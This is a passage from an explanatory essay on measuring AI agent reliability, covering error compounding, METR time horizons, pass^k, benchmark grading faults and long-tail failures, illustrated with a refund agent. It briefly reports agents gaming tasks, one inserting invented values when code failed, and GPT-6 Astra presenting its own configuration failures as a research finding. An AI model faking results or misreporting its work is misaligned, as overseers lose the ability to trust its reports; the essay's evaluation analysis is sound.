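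Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave language models a table of words and numbers and told them at every turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. The models only had to follow instructions, without drawing on their own knowledge or making a plan. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without reasoning first. Alibaba's Qwen3 model was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering.

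In a strict chain this effect makes no difference, because the first error already makes the case fail. It matters when the agent could still have fixed that error, or when one conversation covers many cases. If the refund agent handled a whole day's customers in a single conversation, a mistake in the morning might make mistakes in the afternoon more likely. Starting a new conversation for each customer avoids this and has little downside.

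### The constant-hazard model

Refund cases have countable steps, but much other work doesn't. In his 2025 paper *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord instead counts the minutes a human expert would need for the task. In his model, the agent has the same chance of a fatal error in each of those minutes. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard*. The model is *p*ⁿ with very small steps.

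A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Success on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). With a half-life of one hour, the agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Turning the formula around, the longest task at which the agent still succeeds at a rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*):

| Success rate | Task length as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 12 hours |
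|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32, or about a third | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, because *p*ⁿ is then 0.99⁶⁹, which is almost exactly one half.

The model also explains how Karpathy's march of nines could arise. For tasks much shorter than the half-life, the failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to the half-life, so cutting failures tenfold requires a half-life ten times as long, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If the half-life doubles at regular intervals, each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time.

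### How METR measures time horizons

Ord took his data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

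METR began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number to 228 in January 2026. The tasks range in length from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For tasks with no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Each agent then attempts each task six to eight times. A program scores every run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring.

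METR fits a curve to these results for each agent. Kwa and colleagues gave its formula as

success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × (1/*q* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). The margin of error comes from randomly redrawing the families of related tasks, the tasks and the runs 10,000 times and refitting the curve each time.

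The estimates below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
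| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the agents fail very few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

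Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has since sped up. On the larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.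 Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

If the hazard is constant, a doubling every 3.6 months adds one nine of reliability a year on tasks of a fixed length. At the older rate of one doubling every 207 days, each nine would take about 23 months. That is within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implies, though the match may well be a coincidence.

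The refund agent's thousand daily cases are a thousand short tasks rather than one long one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A company with short tasks therefore needs to know the success rate at the far left of the curve, where the rate is high and small differences in it matter most.

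### How well a constant hazard fits

Ord found that his model fitted METR's 2025 results well but left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task. Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizons should be about a third as long as the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. The agents therefore failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict, given their results on long ones.

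Part of this gap came from a mistake in METR's analysis. Until March 2026, the fitting program penalized steep curves, which lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to 20%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's figures from that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon and 20 minutes for the 80% horizon. The ratio is 2.75, close to the predicted 3.1.

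The gap remained for the strongest model of the time, and it is large enough to matter to the refund agent's owner. Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons, about 12 hours and a little over one hour, differ by a factor of about 11. On a task that takes a person ten minutes, a constant hazard with a 12-hour half-life gives a success rate of 99.0%, while METR's own curve gives about 92%. Over 1,000 cases, that is the difference between 10 failures and about 80. Both numbers are about software tasks, so neither is a forecast for refunds, but anyone who estimates a short-task failure rate from a 50% horizon could be wrong by this much.

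A gap between the curves doesn't prove that the hazard falls as an agent gets further into a task, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and a mixture of them produces a flatter curve. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, and an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is 2.6 hours, and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, about four times shorter.

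*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's records of individual runs to try to separate these two explanations, and finds no evidence that the hazard declines within a task. The result depends on an assumption about the early part of each task, and errors in the human times or correlations between runs could bias it. Still, it makes Ord's account of why agents fail more plausible than the 80% horizons alone would suggest. Under either explanation, a single half-life is unsuitable for predicting success on a mixed set of tasks.

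METR's curve is not an explanation either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the same method to a collection of maths problems, describes the curve as a convenient form and the horizons as summaries of one benchmark. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry compared several alternatives, including a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the hazard rise or fall with task length. The Weibull curve and most versions of METR's curve predicted results about equally well on tasks he had left out of the fitting.

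### Why there is no 99% horizon, and what the critics found

For a company that wants to remove human oversight, the 99% horizon would be much more useful than the 50% one. METR doesn't publish it, because measuring it would take many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks would also badly distort the result, since no agent could score above 99% if 1% of the tasks were impossible. METR expects the horizon at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is reasonable, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now.

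Nor can we find an agent's 99% horizon by extending a curve fitted at lower success rates, because the result depends on which curve we choose. Suppose an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is then 1/207 of its 50% horizon on METR's curve, and 1/408 on a Weibull curve through the same two points. A constant hazard would give 1/69. If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes on METR's curve, under two minutes on the Weibull curve, and about ten minutes with a constant hazard.

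There may be no task length at which agents succeed 99.9% of the time. Barry noted that the agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, so one of his alternative curves caps their success rate at 99.5% for tasks of any length. He based the cap loosely on research that estimates people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If every step of a refund case had the same 0.5% chance of failure, the agent would get 95.1% of cases right and 49 a day wrong, however simple the cases were.

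These easy failures also distort the published horizons. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The fitted curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the change only added successes, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. He found that reasonable alternative methods would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a handful of research tasks on which it did very well.

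The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

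Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal proportional increases in the time a task takes a human always add the same difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, allowing the relation between time and difficulty to curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their fits predicted unseen results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, though for the strongest models the two versions nearly coincide. Most refund cases would take a clerk between 2 and 30 minutes, and in that range a quicker case is not necessarily safer to leave to an agent.

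None of these critiques overturns the trend, but they mean that any single time horizon is accurate only to within a factor of two or so. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, where agents succeed less often. The shop cannot get its agent's failure rate from a time horizon. It will have to measure that rate on refund cases, which takes very many trials when failures are rare.

### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

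*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks.

More attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 99.6%, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.4%. Pass@k is the right measure when there is a reliable way to pick out a good attempt, such as running tests on code. The shop can't choose among attempts, because the first one sends the money. It also gets the same kinds of complaint every day and needs the agent to handle them correctly every time, so pass^k is closer to what it needs to measure.

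As with outcome consistency, neither measure can be calculated from the average success rate alone. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's horizon in its first tests. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average would be 50%, the same as if it had a 50% chance of success on every task.

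| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin toss | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| A third always succeed, a third never do, a third are coin tosses | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and METR's curves were correct, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Retrying therefore helps less than the coin-toss calculation suggests, but the agent is also much more consistent on the tasks it can do.

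The shop could run the agent eight times on each of a few hundred old cases, in a test system where no money moves, and sort the results by kind of complaint. Kinds that the agent gets wrong every time should go to a clerk. Kinds that it gets right every time are candidates for its operating domain, but eight successes on a case are weak evidence, because an agent that gets the case right only 90% of the time will still pass all eight runs 43% of the time.

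## Reading a benchmark success rate

Before the shop tests the refund agent on its own cases, it will probably see a score from the agent's vendor, such as 92% on a customer-service benchmark. A grader, usually a program, marks each attempt at a fixed set of tasks as a pass or a fail. The score is good evidence of how the agent will handle the shop's refunds only if the grader marks correctly, a pass means the work is usable, the agent passed by doing the work, and the tasks resemble the shop's cases. Researchers have measured how often each of these conditions fails.

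### Errors in the grading

τ-bench is the benchmark closest to the refund agent's job, and 24 of its 50 airline tasks are faulty. Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 out of their reliability tests. Anyone who quotes a score on all 50 is quoting a number that depends on the faults for nearly half its tasks.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several ways of finding such faults. One method gave two AI models the transcript of a failed run, the airline's written policy and the answer key. The models could blame the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a flaw in the task best explained the failure. Because this method starts from failed runs, it finds only the faults that make agents look worse than they are.

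Other benchmark faults inflate agents' scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Some simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids. The correct outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues estimated that faults in task design and grading can make an agent's score too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms.

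The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same problem. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 23 on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The refund shop could easily make the same mistake. If its test only compares the ledger with the correct one, a crashed agent will pass on every improper claim because it issues no refund. The test should also require a reply that gives the customer the right reason.

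The method of grading makes a large difference. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of them (15.3%) were marked wrongly or failed because of a fault in the benchmark. WebArena, which compares the agent's answer with a stored one, had rejected acceptable work in 21.7% of its audited failures, including a correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, and 21.7% of its audited failures came from tasks that no longer worked because a search engine had closed or a site now blocked automated visitors. WorkArena checks the records that the agent should have changed, and the audit found no wrong verdicts among its 24 audited failures. That is encouraging for a refund agent, whose work also ends in a record. However, a grader that was wrong one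 time in ten would still show no errors in a sample of 24 about 8% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a standard test can become unreliable. It has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and its grader runs the tests that came with the original human fix. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 to repair faults in an earlier one, and it became the usual measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support and recommended a different benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers.

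Newer benchmarks have similar faults, but some of their builders look for them before publishing. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents on emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correction. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed, to show that they were possible. Running the official solution through the grader takes even less work. *Veritas* did this for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, and the official solution failed on 22 of them. Some of these failures may come from differences in computer setup, but a company that runs a benchmark on its own computers faces the same risk.

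Grading errors also affect weak and strong agents differently. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a share *a* of correct results and wrongly accepts a share *b* of incorrect ones. An agent with a true success rate *s* then scores *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*. With *a* = 2% and *b* = 20%:

| True success rate | Score | Real failures in 1,000 cases | Failures the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.8% | 400 | 332 |
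| 90% | 90.2% | 100 | 98 |
| 99% | 97.2% | 10 | 28 |

The same grader reports too few failures for the weak agent and almost three times too many for the strong one. In the last row, 20 of the 28 reported failures are correct work, and the grader misses two of the ten real failures. A grader that is good enough to rank agents with success rates near 60% may therefore be useless for counting the failures of an agent at 99%, which is the range that matters for removing oversight.

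### Passing tests and usable work

A grader can apply its tests correctly and still pass work that isn't ready to use. In August 2025, METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when people reviewed the code as a maintainer would, they found none of it ready to merge into the projects. Much of it did roughly the right thing but lacked adequate documentation, formatting or tests of its own. METR estimated that the code that passed still needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair per task, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the whole task.

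That model is now old, and 18 tasks is a small sample. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that also grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In the comparison Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Maintainers also send back a good deal of code written by people, so it is fairer to compare that score with the merge rate for a competent developer's first drafts than with 100%. Even so, about half of the best model's changes would need more work.

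Unlike a nearly finished code change, which a developer can repair, a nearly correct refund leaves the customer with the wrong refund. The shop's closest equivalent to unmergeable code is a case in which the agent refunds the right sum but also promises a voucher that the rules don't allow. This case passes a check of the ledger but counts as a wrong refund under the shop's definition of failure. The grader therefore has to read the messages as well, so it is usually a person or another AI model, and either can make mistakes.

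### Exploits and leaked answers

An agent can also pass without doing the task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) looked for this with automated analysis of agents' logs, the records of every action they took. In some tasks, agents had to reproduce published research results by running the original code. When the code gave errors, an agent built on DeepSeek V3 edited a file to insert invented values. Another, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came across the answer in a copy of the benchmark on the internet. It didn't use the answer, but checking only the final number would not have shown whether it had.

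The logs also contain mistakes that would cost a business money. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent built on GPT-5 completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. On another task, it recorded no chargeable bags when the customer should have paid $50 for one. A pass rate would not distinguish these mistakes from harmless ones, so the logs are worth reading even when nobody suspects cheating.

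Answers can reach the model during training too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin tried to find out how much of METR's original benchmark was public. Of the 35 families of longer tasks he could identify, 11 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Success on those tasks is therefore weaker evidence of ability, though this doesn't prove that any model had memorized an answer. A company can ask the seller which tasks were public before the model's training ended and what the score is without them.

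The shop's own tests could leak the answers in a more mundane way. If it runs the agent on last year's complaints, the customer's file may already contain the clerk's decision, the payment and a note that explains both. An agent that reads the whole file, as it should, would score very well by copying the clerk. To prevent this, the shop has to restore each file to its state on the day the complaint arrived. It should also keep some cases away from the engineers who improve the agent, since repeated tuning on the same cases will raise the score on them more than on new ones.

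### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR listed the main ways its original tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score every task, which rules out most work that calls for judgment. The tasks involve no other agents, and few have tight limits on resources. The agent can usually recover from a single mistake, and its surroundings rarely change unless it changes them. Witkin repeats this list in his critique, although he considers METR's method of collecting human completion times a more serious problem. METR also rated each task for messiness, a score that combines 16 such features. On the messier half, none of the models in its 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Today's models are far stronger, so the 30% figure is out of date, but the list still describes most benchmarks. A refund agent's work is fairly tidy by these standards, except that a single mistake can be irreversible.

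A company can avoid the problem of artificial tasks by recording how agents do on the work its staff actually give them. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures of this kind, for its own research staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the November update:

| Time a person would need | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
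|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results varied even more by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A single average for "research tasks" would be a poor guide to either job. For the same reason, the refund agent's owner needs a separate success rate for each kind of complaint.

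In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Some interventions may have been unnecessary for success, since a researcher may interrupt an agent because plans have changed, and some of the tasks that people took over might have succeeded anyway. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If more of those were failures than successes, the published success rates are too high.

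These rates would be far too low for an agent that nobody checks, yet OpenAI staff value the agents highly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey of 101 people at the company, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees also complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

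Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

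*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes the next round, which covered six recent models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one job, analyzing a data center. The test may slightly understate progress, because Epoch had removed a basic chart task after Fable 5.1 started producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

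Judgment is hardest to test because there is no answer key. For the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on the design task has still improved in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. One of METR's researchers expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish because there are so few tasks and the grades are so coarse.

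### The dispute over real-work horizons

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the length of task an agent can do by a factor of more than a hundred. His comparison uses the 80% time horizon. He estimated it for the best models using a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. His estimate for the start of September was 26.7 hours.

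He then estimated the same horizon from the companies' own records. The 26.7 hours is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Google had published comparable data with its model Gemini 4 Argon. When he compared each company's data with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and concluded that forecasts based on that trend are badly wrong.

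OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If each band of tasks counts as a single length in the middle of the band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula for time horizons can be fitted to the two rates for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for OpenAI looks reasonable, since the October figure is 16 minutes and a Weibull curve through the same two rates gives 10. The table also supports his claim about slow growth at 80% success. At 50% success, however, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is fairly close to METR's own trend. The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

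Naam's critics replied that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible for any agent or person. Researchers ask for things that turn out not to work, or forget to give the agent access to a file. Benchmark builders try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 44%, and the fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks at that rate would explain a large difference in the horizon, but less than a factor of three.

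The conversion from index to task length is more doubtful. The 26.7 hours was calculated, not measured, and METR had warned in May that its own measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The index also combines different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Converting the overall scores would give Astra the longer horizon on software tasks, even though it scores lower on them.

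Another possibility is that Anthropic is well ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google misses the best agents. Anthropic has published too little to settle this. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, but this is the share of work in which Claude completed most of a task under human supervision, not a success rate. METR had unusual access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Claude's lead in Epoch's workplace test makes it plausible that Anthropic is well ahead. That could help explain the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's staff with the best model from any company, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with themselves.

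Changes in what staff delegate make the trend hard to interpret, as OpenAI cautioned. If 40% of the tasks were monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and the rest were code for running models, with a 25% success rate, the average would be 46.6%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 57.4% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, since people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent. Better models probably explain much of the doubling in the success rate over seven months, but the data can't show how much.

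Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task length by different people's working time. METR timed people who were mostly new to the code they worked on. Witkin cites a few issues from METR's own software on which its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. At that rate, a task that took an outsider five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its horizons would be shorter than METR's by a similar factor even if the agents did equally well on both organizations' tasks. This difference and the impossible tasks could together account for much of the 33-fold gap.

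Naam therefore has good reason to say that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do unattended at work. His larger ratios are much weaker evidence that agents are a hundred times less capable than benchmarks suggest, because the two sides of the comparison use different tasks, different ways of measuring time and, for the ratio of 133, different models. On OpenAI's own work, its agents appear to reach 80% success only on tasks of roughly 10 to 45 minutes, and at the refund shop an 80% success rate would mean 200 failures a day.

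### What a good score establishes

A good score on a sound benchmark shows that the agent can do tasks of that kind, at least in the test's conditions. This is useful because an agent that can't handle a simulated customer won't handle a real one. If the seller's 92% holds up after the shop has checked the grader, the choice of tasks and whether answers leaked, the shop has good reason to try the agent with a clerk who approves each payment. A low score is often more decisive. Once someone has read the failures and found them genuine, the shop has no good reason to let the agent act alone on that kind of case.

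Scores are also useful for comparing agents. When two agents attempt the same tasks with the same tools and grader, the one with the higher score is usually better at those tasks. The ranking may change for another kind of work, as it did between Epoch's index and the work in Epoch's office. The size of a difference is harder to interpret than its direction, because ten more passes on easy tasks raise the score as much as ten more on very hard ones.

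The most useful benchmark for the shop would be its own set of old cases, with the files restored. If a new version of the agent scored lower, the shop would learn of a problem before any customer met it. But even a very high score would not show exactly how reliable the agent is, because the answer key can also be wrong. If the key wrongly fails one correct decision in a hundred, a perfect agent scores 99%, and an agent that is right 99.9% of the time scores 98.9%. To tell the two agents apart, someone would have to check every reported failure by hand, along with a sample of the passes.

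## Looking for failures that nobody listed

The shop's old cases test the refund agent only on situations that have already come up. Customers will also bring complaints that no clerk has seen before, and the agent will get some of them wrong in ways that nobody listed. The shop can't write a test for a failure it hasn't imagined, but it can estimate how often such failures will occur and find some of them before a customer does.

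### Why rare failures remain after testing

Testing finds common failures first because they come up more often. If an agent handles 1,000 refund cases a day, a kind of failure that affects one case in 100 will appear about ten times on the first day, while a kind that affects one in 100,000 will take 100 days to appear, on average. Engineers fix the failures they see, so after a few rounds of testing most of the remaining kinds are rare. How much this matters depends on how many rare kinds there are.

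In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2018) illustrated this with two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and completes a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
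| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear during the test | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, or 1% |
| Distance between surprises if every fix works | almost unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

Both cars have the same record in the test, but the fixes make one nearly perfect and the other only 1% better. Koopman calls the second car's problem a *heavy tail*, another name for the long tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that developing a car only by driving it and fixing its failures may not work when the tail is heavy. It recommends that cars also be able to detect when they meet something unexpected, so that they can stay safe even if they can't interpret it.

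In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide about the real world, but he has since become more certain that the tail is heavy. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he estimated that catching enough rare situations to make the remaining risk acceptable would easily take another decade, if anyone can do it at all.

He assumes that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. If each fix removed 50 related kinds, with no overlap between fixes, the 1,000 fixes would remove half of all the surprises and double the distance between them to 2 million miles. Systems that learn from data do generalize to some extent, and stopping is the right response to many different obstacles. Waymo's low crash rate suggests that this helps a great deal. But a fix may not fully remove even one kind of surprise. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help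 Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

### Known and unknown situations

The car industry has separate standards for faulty parts and for failures in which nothing breaks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is the standard for the second kind. It covers hazards that arise because the designers specified the wrong behavior or because the system doesn't carry out the right behavior well enough. If the refund agent follows the shop's rules exactly, but the rules don't cover orders that two people paid for, any wrong refund that results is a failure of this kind.

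The standard divides situations into four areas, which Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a maker of engineering software, describes by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether anyone knows about them. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An ordinary return, which the agent handles correctly | A gift-card order, which the agent gets wrong |
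| Unknown | A strange complaint that nobody has tried and the agent would get right | A strange complaint that nobody has tried and the agent would get wrong |

The aim is to shrink the set of situations that are both unknown and unsafe, mainly by discovering them. The ISO standard has separate chapters on evaluating the remaining risk from known and from unknown situations, so a company can't meet it just by passing its own list of tests.

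*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) objects that the terminology of industry standards still emphasizes specifically identified hazards and assumes that a human supervises the vehicle. A human driver can deal with hazards missing from the list, but without a driver, those omissions make the car less safe. The shop would also need to widen the scope of the ISO standard, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. If its agent pays out money, the shop should expect fraud from the first day.

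### The chance of a new kind of failure

Sorting situations into four areas doesn't show how large the unknown ones are. A formula from the 1940s does, at least roughly. Suppose the shop grades 10,000 refund cases and finds 200 failures of 60 different kinds, 40 of which appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next case shows a kind of failure outside those 60 is

kinds that appeared exactly once / number of cases = 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

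The reason is that exactly 40 of the 10,000 cases show a kind of failure missing from the other 9,999, so a case picked at random has a 0.4% chance of being new compared with the rest. The next customer's case is compared with 10,000 cases instead of 9,999, so its chance of being new is almost the same. In symbols, if *pᵢ* is the chance that a case shows failure *i*, then after *n* cases the chance that the next one shows a new failure is Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by *n*, is Σ*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is only slightly larger.

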